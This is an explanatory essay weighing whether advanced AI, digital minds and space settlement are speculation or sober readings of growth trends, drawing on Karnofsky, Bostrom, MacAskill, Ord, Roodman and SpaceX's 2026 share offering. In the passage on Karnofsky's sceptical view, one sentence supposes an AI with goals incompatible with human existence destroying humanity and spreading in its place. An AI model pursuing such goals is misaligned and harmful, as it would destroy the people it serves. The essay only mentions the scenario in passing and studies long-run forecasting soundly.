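# Are digital minds, advanced AI and space settlement speculation, or a fair reading of long-run trends?

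## What is expected, and what it means to call it speculation

Some researchers, philanthropists and entrepreneurs expect the human future to differ from the present in three large ways. Artificial intelligence (AI) would do most of the work people now do, including scientific research. Minds would run on computers, and some of these minds might be copied from human brains. People would live in permanent communities beyond Earth, first on the Moon or Mars. Those who expect these changes often say they follow from the history of economic growth and technology. Critics call these expectations science fiction or an ideology. Others expect technology to keep changing life at roughly the pace people in rich countries are used to.

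### Who expects what, and what they do about it

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to invent the next machine. An AI that could do research would take over the inventing too. For this reason Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks such an AI could compress a very long stretch of progress into a few years. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said that Open Philanthropy was making "very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century of all time. He acknowledged that much of the reasoning had existed only in conversations and shared documents. The organisation began a series of long technical reports so that sceptics could examine it. Investors are also putting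 money into AI, though they don't necessarily share Karnofsky's expectations. The radio station KNBA, in *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026), reported that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed papers to list their shares while still spending more cash than they took in.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a brain or built as an AI. Philosophers dispute whether such a mind would be conscious, but some definitions require consciousness. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, count only computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. A digital person is a digital mind that resembles a human in thought and character and that can be copied, paused and run at different speeds. According to the EA Forum entry *Digital person*, Karnofsky uses the term to cover both digital "descendants" of humans and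 whole brain emulations, which are computer models that reproduce the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Few decisions yet rest on the expectation that digital minds will arrive. Caviola and Saad noted that Anthropic had begun to assess the welfare of its AI models, but they knew of no government with a plan for digital minds.

Space settlement means permanent, self-sustaining communities beyond Earth, as distinct from visits and supplied bases. *What is a Space Settlement?*, from the advocacy group National Space Society, gives McMurdo Station in Antarctica as an example of a base that is not a settlement. McMurdo can support 1,250 people, but it is entirely subsidized, no children live there, and nobody intends to settle the continent from it. The Society's brief for designers of an orbital settlement, *OSSDP Terms of Reference v12*, is more exact. It defines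 "permanent" as meaning that people intend to live there their whole lives, and "economically self-sustaining" as meaning that residents earn enough to pay for imports and repairs and to save a little. A settlement could meet that standard and still fail if the supply ships stopped. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, seems to have a stricter standard for Mars. The company thinks a self-sufficient city there would need upwards of a million people and millions of tonnes of cargo, according to Asianet Newsable's *As SpaceX IPO Nears, Elon Musk Says Moon Comes First*.

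Large sums are now connected to space settlement, but they don't measure anyone's confidence in a Mars colony. SpaceX raised some $75 billion in June 2026, in the biggest initial share offering in history. The company told investors that it wants to expand its rocket and satellite businesses and build AI infrastructure, including data centres in orbit, so a buyer of the shares may have little confidence in the colony. Its board has also promised Musk a billion further shares if the company's market value passes a series of milestones up to $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony on Mars reaches a million inhabitants. *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026) valued the award at $165 billion at that day's share price. Because the award pays out only if the colony exists, it doesn't show that the board expects one. Professionals disagree even about the ordinary business. KNBA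 reported that analysts at Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, when the market put it above $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

### Four claims that need separate answers

Disputes about these futures often fail to separate four claims: that something is possible, that it will happen eventually, that it will happen this century, and that it would be good. Evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next. Physics and engineering bear on whether something is possible. Whether it ever happens also depends on whether enough people want it and will pay for it. Predicting when it will happen requires some idea of the rate of progress, and engineering can't settle whether it would be good.

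Someone might accept that people could live on Mars, since crews already live in orbit for months and no law of physics forbids a larger shelter further away. She may still doubt that anyone will ever settle there, because Antarctica is much easier to reach and has air, and nobody has settled it. The economist Robin Hanson raises a related doubt in *The Economics of Science Fiction*. He lists space colonies among the "dreams of autarky", futures in which some part of the economy depends unusually little on the rest, and objects that a worldwide division of labour made people rich. He suspects that they will not give it up "for a long time to come". This objection applies to self-sufficient colonies in the near future, but it doesn't rule out colonies that trade or colonies in the distant future.

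Someone who expects a species with many thousands of years ahead of it to reach Mars eventually can still doubt that it will happen this century. LatestLY pointed out in *Inside Musk's SpaceX IPO Prospectus* that there is currently no way to carry even one person to Mars. SpaceX gave no timeline for the colony in its prospectus, citing the need for new and unproven technologies, and Gioino found traders on the prediction market Kalshi giving the company less than a 20 percent chance of sending humans to Mars by 2030. Musk had long spoken of a Mars city by 2050, but in February 2026 he wrote that SpaceX had turned to building a city on the Moon, which it could "potentially" do in under ten years, whereas Mars would take more than twenty. He reasoned that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days but for Mars only every 26 months, so engineers can learn from their mistakes much faster on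 the Moon. None of this rules out settlement by 2100, because the Kalshi odds only cover the period to 2030 and a schedule can slip by thirty years and still fit within the century.

Finally, she could expect cities on Mars within her grandchildren's lifetime and still think building them would be a mistake. SpaceX argues in its prospectus, quoted by NDTV Profit in *SpaceX IPO Opens Tomorrow*, that staying on one planet leaves humanity open to extinction: "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." An opponent might answer that the same money would protect more people if spent on Earth, or ask who would govern the cities. One writer for the National Space Society includes self-government in the definition of a settlement, and calls a habitation without it a colony.

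In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people with relevant expertise about each of the four claims separately for digital minds. The respondents included digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90 percent probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The estimate was 73 percent that anyone will ever create one, and 65 percent that it will happen by 2100. The estimate drops 17 points between "possible" and "ever" but only 8 between "ever" and "by 2100", so respondents evidently thought that if digital minds come at all, they will probably come fairly soon. They reached no consensus on whether the lives of such minds would go well on balance, though they leaned slightly towards yes.

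Caviola and Saad warn that the sample behind these percentages probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important, since they recruited partly through research groups devoted to the subject. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola said that only about 23 percent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. Yet he and Saad also cite a larger survey, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which the median member of the American public gave AI with subjective experience a 50 percent chance of existing by 2050, as did the median AI researcher. These two findings about the public are hard to reconcile. Perhaps people who have never considered the matter give answers that depend heavily on how the question is worded.

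### Trend, feasibility and story

Calling a forecast speculation should be a complaint about its support, which is a separate matter from its strangeness. Karnofsky concedes in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that the futures in science-fiction films "seem very tame" beside the one he expects, but that alone counts neither for nor against him. Hanson thinks the link with fiction has distorted the whole subject. In his account, academics avoid the far future so that nobody will mistake them for "sloppy wishful thinkers". Enthusiasts who carefully work out the physics of starships tend to know little social science, and economists who look more than a few years ahead usually set particular technologies aside and assume the economy will work much as it does today.

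The support can be of three different kinds. Extrapolation infers a future value by continuing a measured past pattern, with or without an account of what causes it. A parent who has marked a child's height on a door frame, and seen it rise by 6 centimetres a year, can say fairly confidently how tall the child will be next birthday. But continuing the same line from 120 centimetres at age seven would make the child 2.58 metres tall at thirty. Extrapolation is useful because it yields dates and amounts, but it fails when whatever drove the pattern stops, and the past measurements alone don't show when that will happen. Hanson's work on economic history is an ambitious extrapolation. He describes the past as a sequence of growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth, and asks what another change of mode would bring.

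A feasibility argument uses known physics, or an example in nature, as evidence that something can be built. That evidence doesn't establish when people will build it, or whether they ever will. Karnofsky uses the brain as his example. Brains are small, plentiful and made of inexpensive materials, and they do science, so he sees no reason why people could not build something else that does it. In *Digital People FAQ*, on his blog Cold Takes, he writes that there is no good way to forecast when neuroscientists will understand the brain well enough to copy one, and that they do not seem anywhere near it. His view that digital people could arrive within decades also depends on the premise that advanced AI will speed up research.

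A story about the future can be consistent without being likely. A couple with a lottery ticket can plan how to spend the winnings without contradicting themselves, but this doesn't improve their chance of winning. Adding detail makes such a story more vivid but less probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to come true. Karnofsky's FAQ contains a story of this kind, in which tens of thousands of people pay a modest price for a brain scan and their copies live in a simple virtual town, hold long contracts for server time, take jobs, marry and have digital children. He presents it as an aid to imagination and states that no argument depends on it, so it gives readers no reason to think digital people are more likely.

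In practice the three kinds overlap. Karnofsky introduces digital people through successive editions of a football video game, in which the player Jerry Rice looks increasingly lifelike, and he calls the idea "in some ways" an extrapolation of what programmers already do. But the improvement was mainly in the picture of Rice on the screen. The series doesn't measure progress towards a mind like his, and Karnofsky says that nobody knows how to write software that would respond to the world as a particular person does.

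### Steady growth and growth that speeds up

The main measured trend in the dispute is the growth of gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year. Much of the answer depends on whether that growth is exponential or faster.

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every year. At 3 percent, 100 becomes 103 after one year and 106.09 after two, because the second year's 3 percent applies to 103. At that rate, it doubles about every 23 years and after a century is about nineteen times its original size.

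In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 24 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this series with steady growth of 3 percent, with both starting at 1.

| Years from the start | Size at a steady 3 percent | Size when each doubling takes half as long | Length of the latest doubling | Yearly growth during that doubling |
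|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.0 | 2 | 24 years | 2.9 percent |
| 36 | 2.9 | 4 | 12 years | 5.9 percent |
| 42 | 3.5 | 8 | 6 years | 12 percent |
| 45 | 3.8 | 16 | 3 years | 26 percent |
| 46.5 | 4.0 | 32 | 1.5 years | 59 percent |

For the first 24 years, the two series are almost impossible to tell apart without other data. By year 45, the accelerating series has reached what economists who study the question call explosive growth, roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, or about ten times what is usual in today's richest economies. The sum 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 and so on approaches 48, so the rule implies an endless number of doublings within 48 years and an infinite value at year 48, a date called a finite-time singularity. No economy can be infinite, so the rule must fail before then, but it doesn't show how long before, or whether a crash, a plateau or steady growth at a much higher level would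 follow.

### The outside view and the inside view

A family planning a new kitchen can list the jobs, estimate how long each will take and arrive at six weeks. This is the inside view, a forecast from the particulars of the case. The family can also ask ten neighbours how long their kitchens took and hear that three months was usual. Forecasting from how similar cases turned out is called the outside view. The neighbours' figure includes delays from late deliveries and burst pipes, which nobody thinks to put on a list. But it may mislead if this family has already bought every part and one of them is a plumber.

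A forecaster taking the inside view of space settlement looks at what SpaceX has done and plans to do, including the 650 flights of its Falcon 9 by the day of the share offering, the test flights of the much larger Starship, and the uncrewed cargo flights to Mars planned from as early as 2028. A forecaster taking the outside view looks at what became of earlier plans to settle space, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar. Musk said on the day of the offering that he had given SpaceX less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding at all, and anyone who judged it by the usual fate of new rocket companies might have agreed. The company flourished, which does not show the estimate was bad, since things with a one-in-ten chance do happen. But because of that success, a forecaster can now compare the Mars colony either with other promises to settle space or with other things SpaceX set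 out to do, and the two comparisons give very different odds.

Economic growth presents the same choice on a larger scale, because what we expect of the next century depends on whether we compare it with the last 150 years or the last ten thousand. People who consider radical change the sober forecast start from the longer record, in which growth has sped up before, and argue that AI could speed it up again. Those who expect gradual change give more weight to the recent record, in which the richest economies have absorbed a series of major inventions without growing much faster. Other critics consider the radical futures fiction, and say that their advocates have combined feasibility arguments with consistent stories and called the result a trend.

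## The case that radical change is the sober reading

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Karnofsky argues that every view of humanity's long-run future is extraordinary, including those that sound cautious. He considers three possibilities: humanity, or something descended from it, will gain the power to spread through the galaxy soon, gain it much later, or never spread at all. If he is right that all three are extraordinary, the many people who reject digital minds and settled planets as too strange to be true must still accept something just as strange.

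### Soon, later or never

Karnofsky thinks there is a good chance that advanced AI will set off an explosion in productivity by 2100. Spacecraft could then carry robots to other stars to mine materials, build computers and construct settlements powered by starlight. He argues that this would put people alive today in an astonishing position, though he doesn't claim it would be a good thing. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody has filled the galaxy yet. He estimates that our descendants could fill it in about another 1.4 billion years, even at the speed of today's fast spacecraft. We would be living at the very start of the galaxy's change from almost lifeless to populated, before nearly everyone who will ever exist.

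The view Karnofsky calls "conservative" is that expansion into space will happen, but much later than he thinks. Someone who holds it may think that AI still needs a great many scientific breakthroughs and that expansion is 500 years off, which is longer than the time since Isaac Newton. Or they may expect civilisations to collapse and recover many times, so that expansion takes 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilisation has existed. On a one-metre-wide chart of the universe's history, 100,000 years would take up about 0.007 millimetres, a tenth of the thickness of a hair. Karnofsky's date and the conservative date would fall on the same dot, so he treats the two views as the same "in the scheme of things".

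The two views look the same only because of the chart's galactic scale. That dot covers all of recorded history, including the fall of Rome, as well as the near future. Karnofsky grants that the conservative view is less urgent for people now alive. Anyone deciding what to do about AI in the next twenty years needs to know which view is right, and the chart can't show that.

The "skeptical" view is that neither humans nor their digital descendants will ever spread through the galaxy, and Karnofsky lists ways it could turn out to be right. Space travel, or mining and building on other planets, may be effectively impossible. Perhaps nobody will want to go, or opponents of settlement will stop those who do. Settlements may not last. Humanity may destroy itself first, although if the cause were an AI with goals incompatible with human existence, that AI might spread in our place. Aliens may get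 there before us, or may already be here and in hiding. Or all of this may be a dream or a simulation. He puts the combined probability of these possibilities at more than 50 percent, so he agrees that our descendants will probably never settle the galaxy. He disagrees only with people who think that outcome overwhelmingly likely. He thinks they would need "wild" confidence about the limits of technology, the choices people will make over an immense period, or some other item on the list.

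A sceptic can be nearly certain that expansion into space will fail without being very confident that any one obstacle will stop it. Suppose expansion has to clear five independent hurdles, with a 50 percent chance of clearing each. The chance of clearing all five is about 3 percent. If the chance at each hurdle is 80 percent, the overall chance is 33 percent. This reasoning depends on the hurdles really being independent, but the better answer to the sceptic is that a civilisation that survives can try the same hurdle again, perhaps for thousands of centuries.

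### What the empty sky implies

Karnofsky would have found it unremarkable if we lived in a galaxy already full of inhabited planets and knew from its history that we were latecomers, or if space travel and computers seemed permanently out of reach. Instead, expanding through the galaxy looks feasible and nobody appears to have done it. This is close to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when they could have arisen around so many stars.

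The forecast for humanity depends on why we see no signs of other civilisations. If intelligent life arises often but something always prevents it from spreading, the same thing would probably prevent us, and the empty sky would be evidence for the sceptical view. If intelligent life hardly ever arises, our ancestors have already taken the most improbable steps towards a settled galaxy, and the empty sky is no evidence of an obstacle ahead.

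Karnofsky favours the second answer, relying on *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. People who estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy usually multiply together a series of best guesses, such as the share of planets on which life begins. The paper replaces these single guesses with ranges wide enough to reflect how little anyone knows. Suppose, as a made-up example, it is equally likely, for all we know, that intelligent life arises around one star in a million or around one in a million million. The galaxy has some 100 billion stars, so the higher rate would produce 100,000 civilisations and the lower rate a tenth of one. The average is about 50,000, which makes the silence baffling. But there is also a 45 percent chance that the galaxy contains none, so nobody should be very surprised to hear nothing.

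This removes one reason to expect that we will fail, but it gives no reason to expect that we will succeed, since a species could be alone in the galaxy and still never leave its own star. Karnofsky says he would move a long way from his present view if astronomers found signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, because whatever had kept that species from expanding would probably stop us too.

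### Bostrom's four futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) also argues, in *The Future of Humanity*, that the long-run future is unlikely to resemble the present, and his argument doesn't rely on the empty galaxy. He divides the possibilities into four families. Humanity may die out. Advanced civilisations may collapse and recover in an endless cycle. Humanity may reach a permanent plateau at or somewhat above today's level of technology. Or it may reach a "posthuman condition", a level of technology or wealth that radically changes human life, for example through enormously longer lifespans or a vastly larger population. Such a change need not involve altering human biology.

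Bostrom thinks a plateau grows less likely the further ahead one looks, even though it sounds like the modest option. A plateau requires civilisation to stay within a narrow band of development, and every century brings some chance of leaving the band, upwards or downwards. If that chance is 1 percent per century, the probability that civilisation is still inside the band is 37 percent after 10,000 years and about 1 in 23,000 after 100,000 years. Repeated collapse also grows less likely over time, and it requires a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that saw it coming, but never strong enough to kill everyone.

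The calculation assumes that the chance of leaving never shrinks towards zero, but Bostrom allows that it might. A very stable government with much greater powers of surveillance could decide to keep things as they are, so he thinks the plateau is somewhat more likely to last than the cycle of collapse.

He also asks what could hold technology at a plateau. He sees nothing in the laws of physics that rules out a posthuman condition. Difficulty alone would only cause delay, as long as people can divide the problem into feasible steps. Some technologies may be too complex to build by trial and error, but this would cause a plateau only if it were true of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. Humanity might decide to stop, but for tens of thousands of years it would have to prevent every country and underground movement from continuing. The mind control or surveillance needed to enforce such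 a ban might itself transform human life.

These are good reasons to doubt a permanent plateau, but they give less support to any particular future. Bostrom conjectures that if research never effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology could possibly provide. He adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it, so even if the conjecture is true, a civilisation able to settle other planets might leave them empty. Extinction would also end the present condition, and it becomes more probable as time passes.

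Bostrom treats the speed of change as a separate question. People who expect a "singularity", a sudden burst of technological progress that carries humanity into a posthuman condition, usually expect it within a few decades. He points out that a sudden change need not come soon, and that gradual growth could reach the same condition later. If the world economy kept growing at the pace of the half-century before he wrote, he calculates that the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100.

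### Why growth at today's pace must end

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, and most people plan as if it always will. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky tests that assumption with a calculation he adapts from Hanson's blog. He uses growth of 2 percent a year, his estimate for the richest countries, which is lower than the world's growth rate. At 2 percent, an economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is about 3 × 10^70 times its original size.

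For comparison, he estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy. He starts from the highest figure he could find for the mass of the Milky Way, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the Sun, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, to get as many atoms as possible. That gives about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Nobody could fetch material from other galaxies in the time available without travelling much faster than light, so each atom in the Milky Way would have to support five or six economies the size of today's world economy.

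The conclusion depends little on the exact figures. If the galaxy held a million times as many atoms, growth of 2 percent would catch up with them only 700 years later. If growth averaged 1 percent, it would take about 16,000 years to reach the same point, still far less than the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. Energy sets an earlier limit. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use grows by 2 percent a year, within 2,500 years people will be using as much energy as all the stars in the Milky Way give out. If they stay on Earth, the heat will be enough to boil water at the surface in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

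Karnofsky describes three ways in which today's growth might end. It could slow down until the economy reaches its maximum size. A catastrophe could end it. Or growth could speed up, if digital people or advanced AI greatly increased the number of minds at work, and the economy would then reach its maximum size much sooner. Growth that doubled the economy every year could last at most about 250 years, and growth that doubled it every month could last at most 20.

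Karnofsky doesn't think a gradual slowdown is the most likely of the three outcomes, because growth has sped up over the past several thousand years, and a curve that David Roodman fitted to that record reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky also finds that inventions are concentrated in recent times. Isaac Asimov's chronicle of science and discovery begins in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky admits that such books may favour the recent past.

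The limited number of atoms in the galaxy doesn't make any of these endings more likely than the others. At 2 percent a year, the economy would be about five times larger in eighty years, still far below any limit set by the galaxy. Growth could then taper off over the next thousand years, with no explosion and no collapse. Someone who expects steady growth until 2100 can therefore accept the whole calculation. She would only have to give up the belief, which she may never have held, that such growth can go on for ever.

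### Whether value needs atoms

Other readers object that wealth can grow without using more matter. A great novel needs no more paper than a bad one, and a better engine may use less metal. The philosopher William MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that the American economy grew by about half over twenty years without consuming more energy. If people keep finding better ways to arrange the same matter, perhaps growth can continue after the supply of matter stops growing.

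Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, answers by working out how good life would have to become. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that every atom in the galaxy is a person, and that each person has a year of such seconds. This would be worth about 3 × 10^77 of today's world economies, and growth of 2 percent a year would reach it in about 9,000 years. Karnofsky gets 9,150 years because he uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but the error adds little more than a century, which again shows how little the exact figures matter. After another 1,200 years of the same growth, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

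He accepts that this isn't a mathematical proof, and the objection does show that the number of atoms doesn't strictly limit value. The calculation also assumes that 2 percent growth means 2 percent more of whatever people value, and MacAskill doubts that comparisons of wealth mean much over such long periods. For example, someone who wanted dodo meat above everything else would count some people in the past as richer than anyone alive today. But anyone who uses the objection to argue that growth can continue has to accept that lives will become better than anything a human has experienced, by factors with dozens of zeros, which is a stranger future than the explosion it was meant to replace.

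### The suspicion of living at a special time

If growth this fast can last only a few thousand years, people alive now belong to a small, unusual minority of everyone who will ever live. Karnofsky says this was probably the biggest reason he doubted such arguments for years. It seemed very unlikely that he had been born at such a significant time, and much more likely that he had "delusions of grandeur."

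MacAskill turns this suspicion into an argument against the claim, associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, that we live at the "hinge of history". He tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to settle the stars. He measures the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given sum then, rather than investing it for later.

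MacAskill begins with a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before weighing the particular evidence for it. For example, the prior probability that a random person in Scotland is one of the hundred funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. He thinks people should start by regarding themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million, about the same as winning a lottery.

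Evidence can overcome a low prior, but it has to be very strong. Take a milder prior of one in a million, or odds of about 1 to a million. Suppose the evidence favours the claim by 100,000 to 1, meaning we would be 100,000 times more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. The odds then rise to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. Evidence of 100 to 1, which counts as decisive by one common convention, would raise the same prior to only about 1 in 10,000. MacAskill estimates that a clinical trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance provides about 3 to 1. The case for a decisive century consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened yet, and he can't see why these should count for far more than a good trial.

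Improbable things happen constantly. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, and most orders make nobody suspicious. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, an onlooker will conclude that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that one lives at the hinge of history resembles the perfect order, because bad reasoning by the believer would readily explain it. People notice the events around them more than those of other centuries. In ancient China, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later. MacAskill adds that people who, like him, want more done about the risk of extinction have a motive to overstate the danger.

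MacAskill has a second argument that doesn't depend on priors. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that straw produced mice. Such a person would have had little idea how to improve the distant future, and would have done better to leave their money to us. Since knowledge is still increasing, MacAskill expects we would do better to leave ours to our successors. But the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that this comparison mainly shows that people now have more influence than people in the past, and that by MacAskill's own rule about random draws, we ought to find that conclusion improbable too.

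### Where to start counting

MacAskill's result comes mostly from his prior, and his critics have focused on it. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on the Fermi paradox, objects that extinction and some other decisive events can happen only once. Because an early one rules out any later one, he argues, earlier centuries should get more of the probability. He uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, under which something that has not happened in *n* periods has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a first decisive event this century comes to 1 in 2,002.

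Ord prefers to count lives rather than years. About one in twenty of all people who have ever lived is alive now, so measured in lives, the coming century is roughly a twentieth of history so far. This raises the chance to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent under his preferred variant of the rule.

MacAskill answers that the result depends heavily on what one counts. Starting the count of centuries with the first farmers, 10,000 years ago, gives 1 in 102, while starting with the first members of our genus, two million years ago, gives about 1 in 20,000. He also objects that Ord treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives, such as "funniest". Ord accepts the difference, because a very funny person doesn't prevent a funnier one from being born later, whereas extinction prevents anyone from being born later. In effect the two are estimating different things, since Ord's method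 suits estimating when a one-off event will first occur and MacAskill's suits estimating who has the most influence.

Mogensen also objects that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity survives and becomes enormous, whereas Parfit thought our time decisive because humanity might not survive it. If survival is uncertain, it is a mistake to work from the average size of the future population. Imagine two equally likely futures, one in which ten people ever live and one in which a million do. A given person's chance of being the most influential of all is 1 in 10 in the small future and 1 in a million in the large one, so the overall chance is slightly above 5 percent. Working from the average population of about 500,000 would instead give 1 in 500,000. By the same reasoning, if there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the probability of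 being among the million most influential people still to come is at least 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure for a future of a trillion trillion people was one in a million trillion.

The correction is sound, but all of the increase in the prior comes from the possibility that humanity dies out soon, so it gives little comfort to anyone hoping for space settlement. If we assume a long future with many people, the prior is again as tiny as MacAskill's.

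MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual in some ways. We live on a single planet, which almost no one would do in a civilisation spread across the stars. He regards fast growth as the best argument for our importance. Such growth could last about 10,000 years, so if there is even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within those 10,000 years. But this doesn't distinguish our century from the others in that period, and 10 percent shared equally among a hundred centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance.

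In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) also uses the limit on growth to lower the burden of proof for transformative AI, by which he means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but denies that transformative AI in the next few decades is as extraordinary a claim as it seems. He calculates that growth at today's rate can last for only about 82 more centuries. If he is right, then even without any assumptions about AI, ours is likely to be among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

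The table shows how far these starting points differ. Its last column gives the strength of evidence needed to raise each prior to 10 percent.

| Starting point | Prior | Evidence needed to reach 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill: among the million most influential of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million to 1 |
| Mogensen: a 10 percent chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 to 1 |
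| Ord: no decisive event in 2,000 centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 220 to 1 |
| A 10 percent chance shared among 100 fast-growing centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 110 to 1 |
| Ord: the same event, counted in lives | 1 in 20 | 2 to 1 |

The priors don't all concern the same claim, so nobody can just pick the most convenient row. MacAskill's row bears on the hope that people now alive will shape a civilisation spread across the galaxy, and is much less relevant to whether AI will do most human work by 2100. The Industrial Revolution transformed the world without being the last such transformation, and an AI revolution of the same size could come this century and be followed by several larger ones. So someone can agree with MacAskill about the hinge of history and still expect radical change within her lifetime.

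But the long-run arguments don't help her much with that date. Karnofsky's conservative and Bostrom's posthuman future both rely on an enormous number of centuries in which something could change. The 1 percent chance per century that made a lasting plateau so improbable over 100,000 years also gives a 99 percent chance that civilisation is still inside the band at the end of this century. A forecaster who puts the chance of radical change by 2100 much higher needs evidence that this century differs from the thousands that may follow, which the shape of the galaxy and the number of its atoms can't provide.

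## The case for steady and gradual change

The last two centuries are the best evidence of what a single century can bring, because economists have fairly good figures for them. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimates that American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. At that rate it doubles about every 41 years, and over two centuries it has grown almost thirtyfold. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time and changed daily life a great deal, but none of them permanently raised the country's growth rate.

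Perhaps keeping growth at its usual rate requires inventions of this size. In that case, AI could be as important as electricity and still only keep growth at 1.7 percent for the next few decades.

### Why economists start from steady growth

Roodman sets out the conventional forecast fairly before challenging it. The growth rate of the world economy is roughly the growth rate of output per person plus that of population. The richest countries have to invent new technology to grow, while poorer ones can copy what exists and so grow much faster for a while. Japan did this, then slowed as it caught up. As more countries catch up, the world's growth in output per person should fall towards the leaders' 1.7 percent.

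Population growth is also slowing. It is now about 1 percent a year, and even the United Nations' high projection has it falling to 0.7 percent by 2100. Adding 1.7 percent growth in output per person gives 2.4 percent, so the conventional forecast is that the world economy will grow by 2.5 percent a year or less. That would be a slowdown, since world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. The world economy would still be about six times as large in 2100 as it is today.

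Slower population growth could also reduce the 1.7 percent itself. The economist Charles Jones has proposed that a growing population is the ultimate source of steady growth, because more people find more ideas. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that returns to research have been falling for a century, which suggests that keeping growth steady takes more and more researchers. If the population stops growing, the supply of extra researchers must eventually run out, unless machines can do their work.

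In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon also argues for expecting less, because the great inventions of the century after 1870 could happen only once. Piped water freed households from carrying water in buckets, and no later improvement can do that again. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, and airliners have got no faster since. Gordon finds that total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew about a third as fast after 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970.

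Computers brought a short revival in the 1990s. Krugman, also an economist, calls its early end disappointing. He gives equal weight to the great boom after the Second World War, which he thinks owed little to radical new technology. Gordon would reply that the postwar boom came from spreading the earlier inventions to everyone. Gordon's argument explains well why growth slowed, but it is weaker as a forecast. Every invention is a one-off, including the spinning machines of the eighteenth century, and a list of past gains can't show how large the next ones will be.

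### From the laboratory to the workplace

AI systems have improved very quickly, so anyone who expects gradual change has to explain why the economy would not speed up too. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer the best-known explanation in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it will affect the world slowly, in the same way as earlier general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every part of the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

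The route has four stages, and the table shows the speed limit on each. The examples come from the slides Narayanan used to present the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Some lessons come only from use in the real world |
| Innovation | Companies turn capabilities into products | An AI code editor | Customers need products that work reliably |
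| Early adoption | People learn what the products are good for | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits and skills change slowly |
| Adaptation | Organisations, professions and laws rearrange themselves | Extreme personalisation | Many people have to agree to the change |

Language models illustrate the difficulty of the second stage. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that people expect software to do the same thing every time, and that companies are still working out how to build products that meet this expectation with an unreliable technology. The last stage can take longest, because improving a product doesn't change laws or a profession's views. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) mentions air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

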